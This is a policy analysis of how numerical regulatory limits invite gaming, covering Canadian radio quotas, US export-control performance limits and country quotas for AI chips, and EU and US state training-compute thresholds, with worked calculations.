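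The daytime test stops stations from meeting the weekly percentage by playing Canadian songs mostly outside working hours. A station that plays 15 songs an hour from 6 a.m. to midnight plays 1,890 a week, and 662 of them must be Canadian. Under the weekly rule alone, it could play all 662 in the evenings and at weekends. The daytime test requires at least 315 of its 900 weekday daytime songs to be Canadian. France's quota applies to the period from 6 a.m. to 10:30 p.m. as a whole, so a French station can more easily move quota songs into the evening.

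A Canadian station can still play more of its Canadian songs in the early afternoon than during the morning commute. Because the daytime percentage counts plays, it can also reach 35% by repeating a few songs. The rule guarantees Canadian music a place in the daytime schedule, but finding out how many people hear it would require hourly audience figures like CNM's.

The association of Canada's private broadcasters, CAB (2022), objected to the way the regulator checks compliance. It argued that confirming whether every track is Canadian was too ambitious, partly because the regulator has no authority over the companies that supply the data on each song, and proposed a "trust but audit" system instead. Spot checks could catch songs wrongly labelled as Canadian, but an auditor would need the full playlist with times and hourly audience figures to catch a station that plays its Canadian songs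 when few people are listening.

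## Performance limits on AI chips in US export rules

The first US performance limits on AI chips let chip makers choose how to comply, much as French radio stations can partly choose the hours in which they meet their song quota. A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it reached two limits at once, one on processing speed and one on the rate of data transfer between chips, so a company could avoid the requirement by lowering either figure. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lowered the data rate and kept the speed. The US government has since changed what it measures three times, each time with particular chips in mind.

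### The 2022 limits on speed and data transfer

The limits first appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export control office, wanted to keep advanced computing out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A chip needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, if it met both of these conditions:

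- Bit length × trillions of operations per second came to 4,800 or more.
- Data transfer to and from other chips, not counting memory chips, came to 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number a chip processes. Chips can often do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying operations per second by bit length cancels out this difference. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992, which is 4% above the limit of 4,800.

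The bureau used a chip's theoretical peak speed, which it assumed was the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. A company could try to get under the limit by publishing a lower figure, but it would also be telling customers that the chip was slow.

The second condition concerned the speed of the links between chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, each of which does part of the calculation and then exchanges results with the others. Chips with slower links spend more time waiting for those results, so the bureau could expect a limit on link speed to make a chip less useful for training.

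Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips for the Chinese market. They had the same processing speed as the originals but slower links between chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed them around the single parameter of link speed.

How much a buyer loses depends on how long the chips spend exchanging data. Suppose each step of a training run takes 9 seconds of calculation and 1 second of exchange. Cutting the transfer rate by a third, which removes the need for a licence, lengthens the exchange to 1.5 seconds and the whole step from 10 seconds to 10.5. The training run takes 5% longer, or less if engineers can overlap calculation and exchange.

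### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those that were covered. The bureau dropped the data-transfer condition, so processing speed alone could now bring a chip under control. The A800 and H800 were as fast as the chips they replaced, so they now needed a licence.

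The bureau also rewrote the speed formula, because companies had told it that the old wording allowed several different calculations. The new measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (A × B + C) per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each of these steps as two operations. The total covers every processing unit on the chip. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the rules use its highest score.

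Nvidia's H200, a more recent chip, does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, an infrastructure company's account of the later rules. That is 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate steps:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The H200's TPP is therefore 3.3 times the 4,800 limit, which the bureau kept from 2022. The limit can loosen in practice without any change to the chips. If a developer learns to train at 8 bits instead of 16, a chip with the same TPP can do twice as many operations per second.

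A limit on TPP alone could have been evaded because it applies to each chip separately. A designer could split a chip with a TPP of 5,200 and an area of 800 square millimetres into two chips with a TPP of 2,600 each, both well under the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could order twice as many. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. The original chip's density is 5,200 ÷ 800, or 6.5, and each half's is 2,600 ÷ 400, also 6.5, because splitting a chip reduces its performance and area in proportion. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the new measure was aimed at buyers who take smaller chips and "string them together" to match a restricted one.

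Density is performance divided by chip area, so a larger area lowers the score. The bureau anticipated part of this problem and counts only the area of logic circuits that use modern, non-planar transistors, so adding silicon made with older technology doesn't lower the score.

For a data-centre chip going to China, the 2023 rule had these tiers:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
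| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notification, with a 25-day review |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notification, with a 25-day review |
| Anything lower | | No licence under these limits |

The notification tier makes the notch at the licensing limits less sharp. An exporter with a chip just under those limits has to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security before shipping, and the government decides whether the sale can proceed without a licence. The notifications also show the government which chips companies are selling near the limits. The bureau's press release for the new rules, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), describes the density limit as a way to "preempt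 future workarounds".

The limits don't apply to a chip, such as one for games or workstations, if it has a TPP under 4,800 and is "not designed or marketed" for data centres. The bureau wanted to avoid controlling more and more consumer products as they got faster, though Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, was fast enough to be controlled anyway. The exemption makes the treatment of some chips depend partly on what the manufacturer says they are for, much as a car part's treatment under NAFTA depended on its tariff category.

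### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Neither version of the rule limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its own memory. The 2022 text explicitly left memory out of the data-transfer figure, and the 2023 text dropped that figure. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed under the TPP and density limits by giving up much of its processing speed, but kept high memory bandwidth. In the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the H20 was designed specifically for the Chinese market.

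Memory bandwidth matters most when a chip runs a finished model. To produce one token of text, the chip has to read all the parameters it needs from memory. A dense model with 50 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 100 gigabytes. Introl puts the H200's memory bandwidth at 4,800 gigabytes per second, so one H200 can read the whole model 48 times a second and give a single user at most 48 tokens a second. The calculation takes about two operations per parameter, or 100 billion per token. On processing speed alone, the chip could produce about 9,900 tokens a second, roughly 200 times the limit set by its memory bandwidth.

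The table compares the H200 with a hypothetical chip that has the same memory but one-sixth the processing speed. The ratio comes from *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum article that calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20.

| Task | H200 | Same memory, one-sixth of the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Answering one user | 48 tokens a second | 48 tokens a second |
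| Answering many users at once, upper limit | 9,900 tokens a second | 1,650 tokens a second |
| Training, if processing speed is the bottleneck | 100% | 17% |

Companies that run models normally process many users' requests together, because one pass through memory can serve all of them. The slower chip keeps up with the H200 until it handles about 34 requests at once, ignoring the extra memory each conversation needs. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens for each pass through memory, so processing speed is usually the limit, and the slower chip takes about six times as long.

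A chip like this loses most of its value for training models but much less for running them. But *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the AI policy institute IAPS, points out that higher memory bandwidth also helps developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently.

The omission became more important as the industry changed. Kress told investors in May 2025 that AI workloads had shifted strongly towards inference, the industry's term for running models. This shift made TPP a poorer guide to a chip's value to AI companies, and would have done so even if Nvidia had never made the H20.

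### The 2025 licence requirement and its reversal

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia (2025) reported that the requirement also covered any chip that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof" (interconnect bandwidth is the rate of data transfer between chips). The requirement brought memory bandwidth into the controls for the first time and restored interconnect bandwidth, which the bureau had dropped in 2023. The government set these limits by reference to the H20 and informed Nvidia directly, without first publishing a new performance formula.

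The official reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. A separate restriction, also from 2022, covers Chinese computer systems that can perform 100 thousand trillion 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many 32-bit operations, within about 1,180 cubic metres. It applies to a whole installation, so chips that are each under the limits can still end up in a restricted system. The Institute for Progress, a think tank quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, argued that Chinese firms were probably already building such systems with H20s.

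Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, but then could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to Nvidia (2025). It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

The government partly reversed course in August 2025, when it began granting licences for some H20 sales, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing of May 2026. The licence requirement stayed in place and the chip's specifications were the same as in April, when the government stopped its sale, but the government had become more willing to approve sales. Officials also said they expected at least 15% of the revenue, though they never published a regulation requiring it.

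### The January 2026 criteria for H200-class chips

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the much faster H200, and of the MI325X from Nvidia's rival AMD, in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but the bureau now considers applications case by case if a chip is below both of two limits. Introl's figures show where the two named chips stand:

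| | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Under 21,000 | Under 6,500 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 GB/s |

The MI325X is 1% below the first limit. AMD was already selling the chip when the rule appeared, so it had not reduced its performance to fit. The government seems to have picked the chips first and then set the limits to include them.

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both limits, so a chipmaker could avoid the restriction by lowering one figure. The 2026 rule requires a chip to be below both of its limits, so lowering processing speed can't make up for excessive memory bandwidth.

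The definition of memory bandwidth also prevents one form of reclassification. A chip can reach memory in its own package, on the same board or over a link to another device. Exporters must include all of this traffic in the memory figure unless they have already included it in the figure for links between chips, so they can't leave it out of both. The rule sets no ceiling on interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity or power consumption, but exporters must report all three and explain any change in specifications since the chip's launch.

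Before each shipment, an independent US laboratory must now test a sample to confirm the chip's specifications; the brochure alone is no longer enough. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in the buyer or the seller. Nvidia notes that this inspection also brings the chips into the United States, where a 25% tariff applies to them.

The rule leaves little room for another chip designed only for China. It covers products already on sale in the United States and caps exports at 50% of what the company has shipped to US customers, so a model with no US sales would have no allowance.

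Supporters and critics of the policy disagree about how much capability to sell, a question no formula can settle. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that controls should evolve with technology and that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. IAPS expects the sales to improve China's capabilities dramatically, even with the cap. Meeting the criteria only gets an exporter's application considered, so much depends on the officials who decide. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

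The latest company figures show few sales under the new criteria. Nvidia received licences for small quantities from February 2026, but reported in May that it had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether China would let the chips in. In August, its forecast for the following quarter included no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China.

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department addressed this in November 2026. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes an interim rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. A better performance formula would not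 have solved this problem, because a chip has the same TPP whoever uses it.

### Evasion or compliance?

When the 2023 rules came out, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said they would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions". The press release also mentioned closing loopholes but did not accuse Nvidia of breaking any rule. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) described the H20 line as one Nvidia had "explicitly designed to comply" with earlier restrictions.

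The A800 and H800 were lawful, but they also fit the definition of gaming, because Nvidia changed the measured number while keeping most of the training capability. The bureau's finding that chips outside the limits were "nearly comparable" for training is good evidence of this. Nvidia can fairly reply that a published limit defines what companies may sell, and that firms in many fields design products to fall just below a cut-off. In 2022 the bureau had also said it didn't want to interfere unduly with trade.

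The H20 is harder to call gaming. Nvidia gave up much of the chip's processing speed, and the 2023 rule described its revised limits as a way to control chips for AI training. Judged by that aim, the H20 was mostly ordinary adaptation to the rule. The same document also expressed concern about China's deployment of AI models, which the chip's reduced speed did much less to limit. The fault there seems to lie more with the choice of metric than with Nvidia. The bureau had consulted its technical advisory committees extensively on the new parameters, so it could have asked them about memory.

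China's government has also objected to this practice. In September 2025 its antitrust regulator reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them degraded products to comply with US controls. The regulator said this broke the conditions under which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Nvidia now says it can't make a competitive data-centre chip for China that both governments will approve.

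A less precise limit would make it harder to design a chip that falls just below it, but also harder for a company that wants to comply to know whether its chip does. The April 2025 requirement worked this way, since Nvidia's filing mentions a "combination" of memory and interconnect bandwidth without giving a formula for combining them. A chip maker would have to commit to a design before knowing whether it could sell the product, just as Honda shipped its Civics before US Customs had settled which costs counted.

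## Chip quotas and compute shares between countries

A limit on the speed of single chips doesn't restrict how many a buyer can own, so in January 2025 the US government tried to ration chips by country. It set national quotas in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed it already used for single chips, and restricted where large cloud companies could put their chips. It began withdrawing that plan four months later. In January 2026 it tried a different kind of quota, which made exports of some chips to China depend on sales of the same chips in the United States.

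### National allocations under the AI Diffusion Rule

The national quotas come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau wanted companies to build the largest groups of chips, which can train the most advanced models, in countries where it saw little risk of theft or diversion. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could mostly keep buying chips without a licence. The bureau would still normally refuse licences for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. It allocated every other country 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.

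One Nvidia H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the allocation was worth

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

The law firm Perkins Coie also puts the allocation at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Iceland and India would each have received this amount, and either government could have raised its country's allocation by up to 100% by giving the United States security assurances. The allocation was also a notch, because the bureau would normally approve licences until a country had used up its allocation and refuse them afterwards.

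But 790 million TPP was not a ceiling on the chips in a country, because other routes had their own limits:

| Route | Who shares the limit | TPP | In H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | Each ultimate owner, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National allocation | All licensed buyers in the country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Approved company | Each company, in each country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

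Small orders needed no licence. Under the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the bureau tracks each national allocation by adding up the chips it has licensed, so exempt orders apparently would not have counted. Thirty unrelated companies in one country, each buying the maximum exempt amount, could have brought in 807 million TPP in one year, more than the country's three-year allocation.

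That would have been lawful use of a generous exemption, whereas one company posing as thirty would have been gaming it. The drafters blocked the simplest way of doing this by applying the limit to the ultimate parent that owned the chips and counting shipments from all sellers, so thirty subsidiaries would have shared one allowance. However, buyers certified their own totals, and a hidden common owner would have been harder to catch.

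The largest route was for companies that met the bureau's security standards. By 2027 each could have held 6.4 times the national allocation in a single country, and none of its chips would have counted towards the 790 million. A country with three such companies could have held about a million H200s, or twenty times its nominal quota. The bureau intended the small national allocation to push buyers into the approval scheme, and it set the larger limits to keep approved companies about a year behind the chip clusters needed for the most advanced models.

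The rule was less clear about whether missing chips still counted towards a country's limit. The bureau described the national allocation as an installed base, which would exclude chips that were lost, damaged, relocated or resold, but its running total counted licences issued. If the bureau subtracted missing chips, a country at its limit could report 1,000 lost and import 1,000 more. The country would still be within its quota even if smugglers had taken the missing chips to China.

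### Location shares for approved cloud companies

Cloud companies from the United States and the allied countries could apply for a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. According to reports on the rule, approved companies had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in the United States and close allies, and could put at most 7% in any one other country. US companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. These figures match the Federal Register text, which states them all as limits on what a company may put elsewhere. The 7% limit applies only outside the allied group, so a US company could have put 40% of its chips in Japan.

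The Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions for approved companies defined the denominator as the TPP of all advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. A company with 2 million H200s could put 7% of them, or 140,000, in Brazil, while a company with 100,000 could put only 7,000 there. The rule limited the share each company could place in Brazil but not the total number of chips there, because several companies could each place 7%.

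A company at the 25% limit for non-allied countries needs three units of computing power in the United States or allied countries for each unit it adds elsewhere. One more H200 in Brazil therefore requires 47,496 TPP in the United States or an ally. The company could buy three more H200s or keep ten old Nvidia A100s it had planned to scrap. Each A100 has a TPP of 4,992, just enough to count, and the limit covers chips a company owns, whether or not it uses them. Ten unplugged A100s in a Texas warehouse would make room for the H200 in Brazil, much as cheap European films can make room for more American ones in a streaming catalogue.

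US companies could also have exceeded their 50% limit between reporting dates, because the limit applied only on 1 February and 1 August.

Nobody had the chance to try any of this. The bureau began rescinding the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. The bureau said it would publish a formal notice and later a replacement. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, a website for importers, last checked on 26 August 2026 still contains the location shares, which suggests that the bureau had not formally repealed the rule by then.

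### The 50% cap on sales to China

The January 2026 rule on the H200 and similar chips caps exports at half of US sales. Its introduction refers to "total product shipped", which sounds like a count of units, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulatory text uses TPP:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

Both sides of the comparison cover the same product, which the exporter identifies by its speed, memory, bandwidth and power consumption, so US sales of Nvidia's newer chips don't raise the limit for the H200. Every H200 has the same TPP, so counting chips gives the same result as adding up their TPP. The US total runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application, which makes the cap cumulative rather than annual.

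*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* cites an estimate by CNAS, a Washington think tank, that Nvidia may have sold about 2 million H200s in the United States. The table starts from that figure and adds two hypothetical events.

| | Sold in the US to date | Still in use in the US | Permitted exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | 1.0 million |
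| US customers buy 200,000 more | 2.2 million | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| US customers scrap 1 million | 2.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |

Permitted exports rise by 100,000 in the second row because US sales rose, although nobody has reassessed what China could do with the extra chips. The bureau said it wanted to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and tying exports to US sales makes sense for that aim. It makes less sense if the concern is what a given number of chips can do. The starting allowance of a million H200s is about twenty times the national allocation that Brazil would have had under the Diffusion Rule.

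In the third row, China could have almost as many H200s in use as the United States. The cap is based on past shipments and ignores retirements, so it never falls. The numbers could get this close without anyone gaming the rule, because US companies normally replace old chips. The replacements are faster, though, so the American lead in total computing power could be growing at the same time, and a ratio for one ageing product can't show whether it is.

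Nvidia could in principle increase its export allowance by discounting H200s for American buyers, since every two extra US sales permit one more export, but the discounts would be expensive. The exporter must also show that sales to China won't delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers.

In practice the cap doesn't seem to have held back sales. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*) but picked up in the autumn. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's chip generation, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 a chip, that is about 96,000 chips, or about a tenth of the million in the example.

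Colette Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these products to China, but gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the government had issued new export rules the day before.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Any quota that covers more than one product needs a way to add unlike chips together. Researchers often use H100-equivalents, which express a stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s that would match it. The conversion is

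H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's performance ÷ H100's performance)

The result depends on which measure of performance the formula uses. The main version of the H100 has the same arithmetic speed as the H200, but Nvidia's specifications list its memory bandwidth as 3,350 gigabytes per second, compared with 4,800 for the H200 and 2,039 for the larger-memory A100. The last row of the table is the hypothetical chip from the previous section, which has the H200's memory and a sixth of its arithmetic speed.

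| One chip | By 16-bit arithmetic speed | By 8-bit arithmetic speed | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| AMD MI325X | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.79 |
| H200 memory, one-sixth of the speed | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.43 |

The A100's value halves in the second column because it has no hardware for the 8-bit number format that newer chips use in training. It has to do the same work at 16 bits, while the H100 doubles its speed by switching to 8. TPP doesn't show this difference because it adjusts for bit length, so the A100 stays at 0.32 of an H100.

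The gap is widest for the slow chip with fast memory. A country with 100,000 of them has about 17,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed and 143,000 by memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed is the better guide to training capacity, while bandwidth is the better guide to running models when each chip serves one user. A country negotiating a cap would want its chips counted by arithmetic speed, and its rivals would want them counted by bandwidth.

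The Diffusion Rule used TPP, so it valued chips by arithmetic speed alone. It also counted only chips above the single-chip limits. Nvidia's H20 was below them, so a country could have bought any number of H20s without using any of its allocation. More generally, Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls alone can't stop a buyer from pooling weaker chips.

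### Chip limits in treaty proposals

Several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit computing hardware everywhere, including in the United States. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Four set numerical thresholds, and three of those limit chips or their combined speed as well as the total operations used in training. These three, all from 2025, are a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts their speed limits into H100s at 16-bit precision, at which one H100 performs just under 10^15 operations per second.

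| Proposal | Oversight begins | Ban begins |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s (monitoring) | No speed limit listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP per second, about 100 H100s (licence) | 10^19, about 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s (licence) | 10^20, about 100,000 H100s |

An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so half as many would reach each speed limit. A treaty would have to specify the precision, or a country could halve its reported speed by quoting the 16-bit figure. The limit of 16 H100s avoids that problem but requires a conversion for every other chip. A site could hold 96 of the slow chips with fast memory if the treaty converted by arithmetic speed, but only 11 if it converted by memory bandwidth.

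The thresholds also differ in how easily an inspector could find a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use around 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. Their judgment rests on a single study, whose method missed all four sites in its sample below 10 megawatts. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive features visible from outside. Enforcing the 16-chip limit would therefore depend mostly on honest declarations and on tracking chips from the factory.

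Treaty limits would have to fall over time as algorithms become more efficient. Researchers have studied splitting training among small sites, which Ansari lists as one of the main threats to compute-based rules. A treaty with per-site limits would need a way to decide when several sites count as one.

### Owners, renters and idle chips

Regulators can assign a chip to the country where it is, the company that owns it or the customer who uses it. Owners are the easiest to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. In a separate survey of data centres, Epoch AI located 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

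Companies can obscure ownership by buying through subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, which is the best-documented form of avoidance in this area. US rules therefore depend on the country of the buyer's ultimate parent as well as the delivery address.

Leasing is harder to deal with. Under the Diffusion Rule, if a US cloud company rented chips from a Brazilian owner, the chips would have counted towards the owner's limit instead of the US company's 7% limit for Brazil. The bureau required both companies to have approval. A company that had reached its own limit could therefore have leased chips that counted towards another company's. The small-order exemption was looser. It let an owner from an allied country count chips towards the allowance of whichever company operated them, so one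 leasing firm could have supplied many operators with 1,700 H200s each.

Remote use barely counted toward the national totals. A Brazilian company that rented computing power in Ohio would have used none of Brazil's allocation. The bureau intended this, because it wanted foreign customers to keep access to advanced models while the hardware stayed in places it trusted. But it barred approved companies from renting chips to customers from outside the allied group for training the most advanced closed models. A country's quota was therefore a poor measure of the computing power its companies could use, though it was a fair measure of the chips someone could seize or smuggle there.

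The 2026 rule takes more account of users, but only on one side of its ratio. For chips going to China, the exporter must list any remote customers from China and seven other countries. For chips sold in the United States, the exporter must show "end use in the United States", and the rule doesn't specify whether a chip in Texas qualifies if a company in Shanghai rents it. If it does, renting chips in the United States to Chinese customers would help raise the number of chips Nvidia may ship to China.

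Location and ownership also differed in the first H200 deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each had US permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside mainland China. That is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which offers case-by-case review for chips going to China but still presumes refusal for chips going to Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. A cap on exports to China would count only the chips sent there, even though Chinese companies would own all of them.

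Whether to count idle chips depends on the type of rule. A national quota or a treaty limit should include them, since the owner can switch them on at any time. But if a location share includes them, a company can pad its home total with hardware it never uses. Counting only chips in use would prevent this, but the regulator would need to see each company's operating records, and a company could leave its foreign chips idle on the reporting date.

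## Training compute thresholds in EU and US state law

A chip quota counts hardware whether or not anyone uses it, while a training compute threshold counts only the operations used to train one model. A developer can therefore own any number of chips without reaching the threshold. The main difficulty is deciding which operations count as part of a model's training. Two laws with the same numerical threshold can give different results for the same model if only one counts the operations used to generate training data.

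### The thresholds and their history

The US federal government set the first threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order required developers to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found no known model above that line at the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Grok-3 became the first known model to cross the threshold. No model is publicly known to have triggered the reporting requirement while the order was in force.

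The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more cumulative compute than this has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. About 20 models appeared to be over the threshold at the end of 2024. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't pose such risks despite exceeding the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, as algorithms and hardware improve.

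In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should depend on the number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators had responded to objections by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Because the number is in the statute, changing it takes another law.

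The California Legislature also required reports on catastrophic risk from models that a company uses only internally, so a developer can't avoid the law by keeping a model unreleased. New York and Illinois have since adopted the 10^26 threshold. All three state laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to a comparison by the think tank AEI, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, the heaviest duties also depend on the company's revenue.

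### One model, three totals

California's law counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. The law doesn't mention synthetic data, which is text a model writes for use in training. The AI Act's recitals list pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Epoch AI notes that the 2023 US order left out synthetic data, and Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether the order counted fine-tuning.

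Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 3 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data.

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Who would use this total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^24 | Heim and Koessler's proposal; one reading of the 2023 US order |
| Pre-training and later training | 9.5 × 10^24 | California, and probably New York and Illinois; the other reading of the 2023 order |
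| All of the above and synthetic data | 12.5 × 10^24 | The EU |

Only the EU's total crosses 10^25. The model is far below the state thresholds under all three methods, so the choice of method makes no difference there. It would matter for a model ten times larger, which would have 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP by California's count and fall outside the law. Adding the synthetic data would bring that model to 1.25 × 10^26, above the threshold.

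The EU result is less certain than it appears in the table, because the Commission allows a 30% margin of error. A provider whose true total is 12.5 × 10^24 could report 8.75 × 10^24 in good faith and conclude that the presumption doesn't apply.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pistillo and Villalobos consider a developer whose model is below a compute threshold. The developer could train a stronger model from scratch and cross the threshold, or put the same effort into training its existing model further. If the law doesn't count the further training, the existing model stays outside the rules.

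They estimate that fine-tuning raises a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They therefore recommended that the United States count fine-tuning that uses more than 15%. The fine-tuning in the example uses 19%, so it would count under their recommendation.

This proposal would have added a notch. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 14% more for fine-tuning has used 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, but its official total would stay at 9 × 10^25. With 16% more, all the compute would count and the model would exceed the threshold. California avoided the problem by counting all later training, however small.

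The 14.4% figure is also based on weak data. Pistillo and Villalobos say their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure compute savings, and they ask for more research. In the three model families they plot, fine-tuning always took less than 10% of training compute, so none of those models would have reached 15%, but the plots still show large gains on some narrow tasks.

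Reasoning training, a newer use of reinforcement learning that teaches models to work through problems at length, makes a 15% cut-off look worse. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably built on the same base model. The extra training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting o1-high think longer before answering, and the compute figures are guesses. But the same amount of extra pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

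Reinforcement learning raised the score of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition, using about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos's rule would have counted that training but not o1-high's training.

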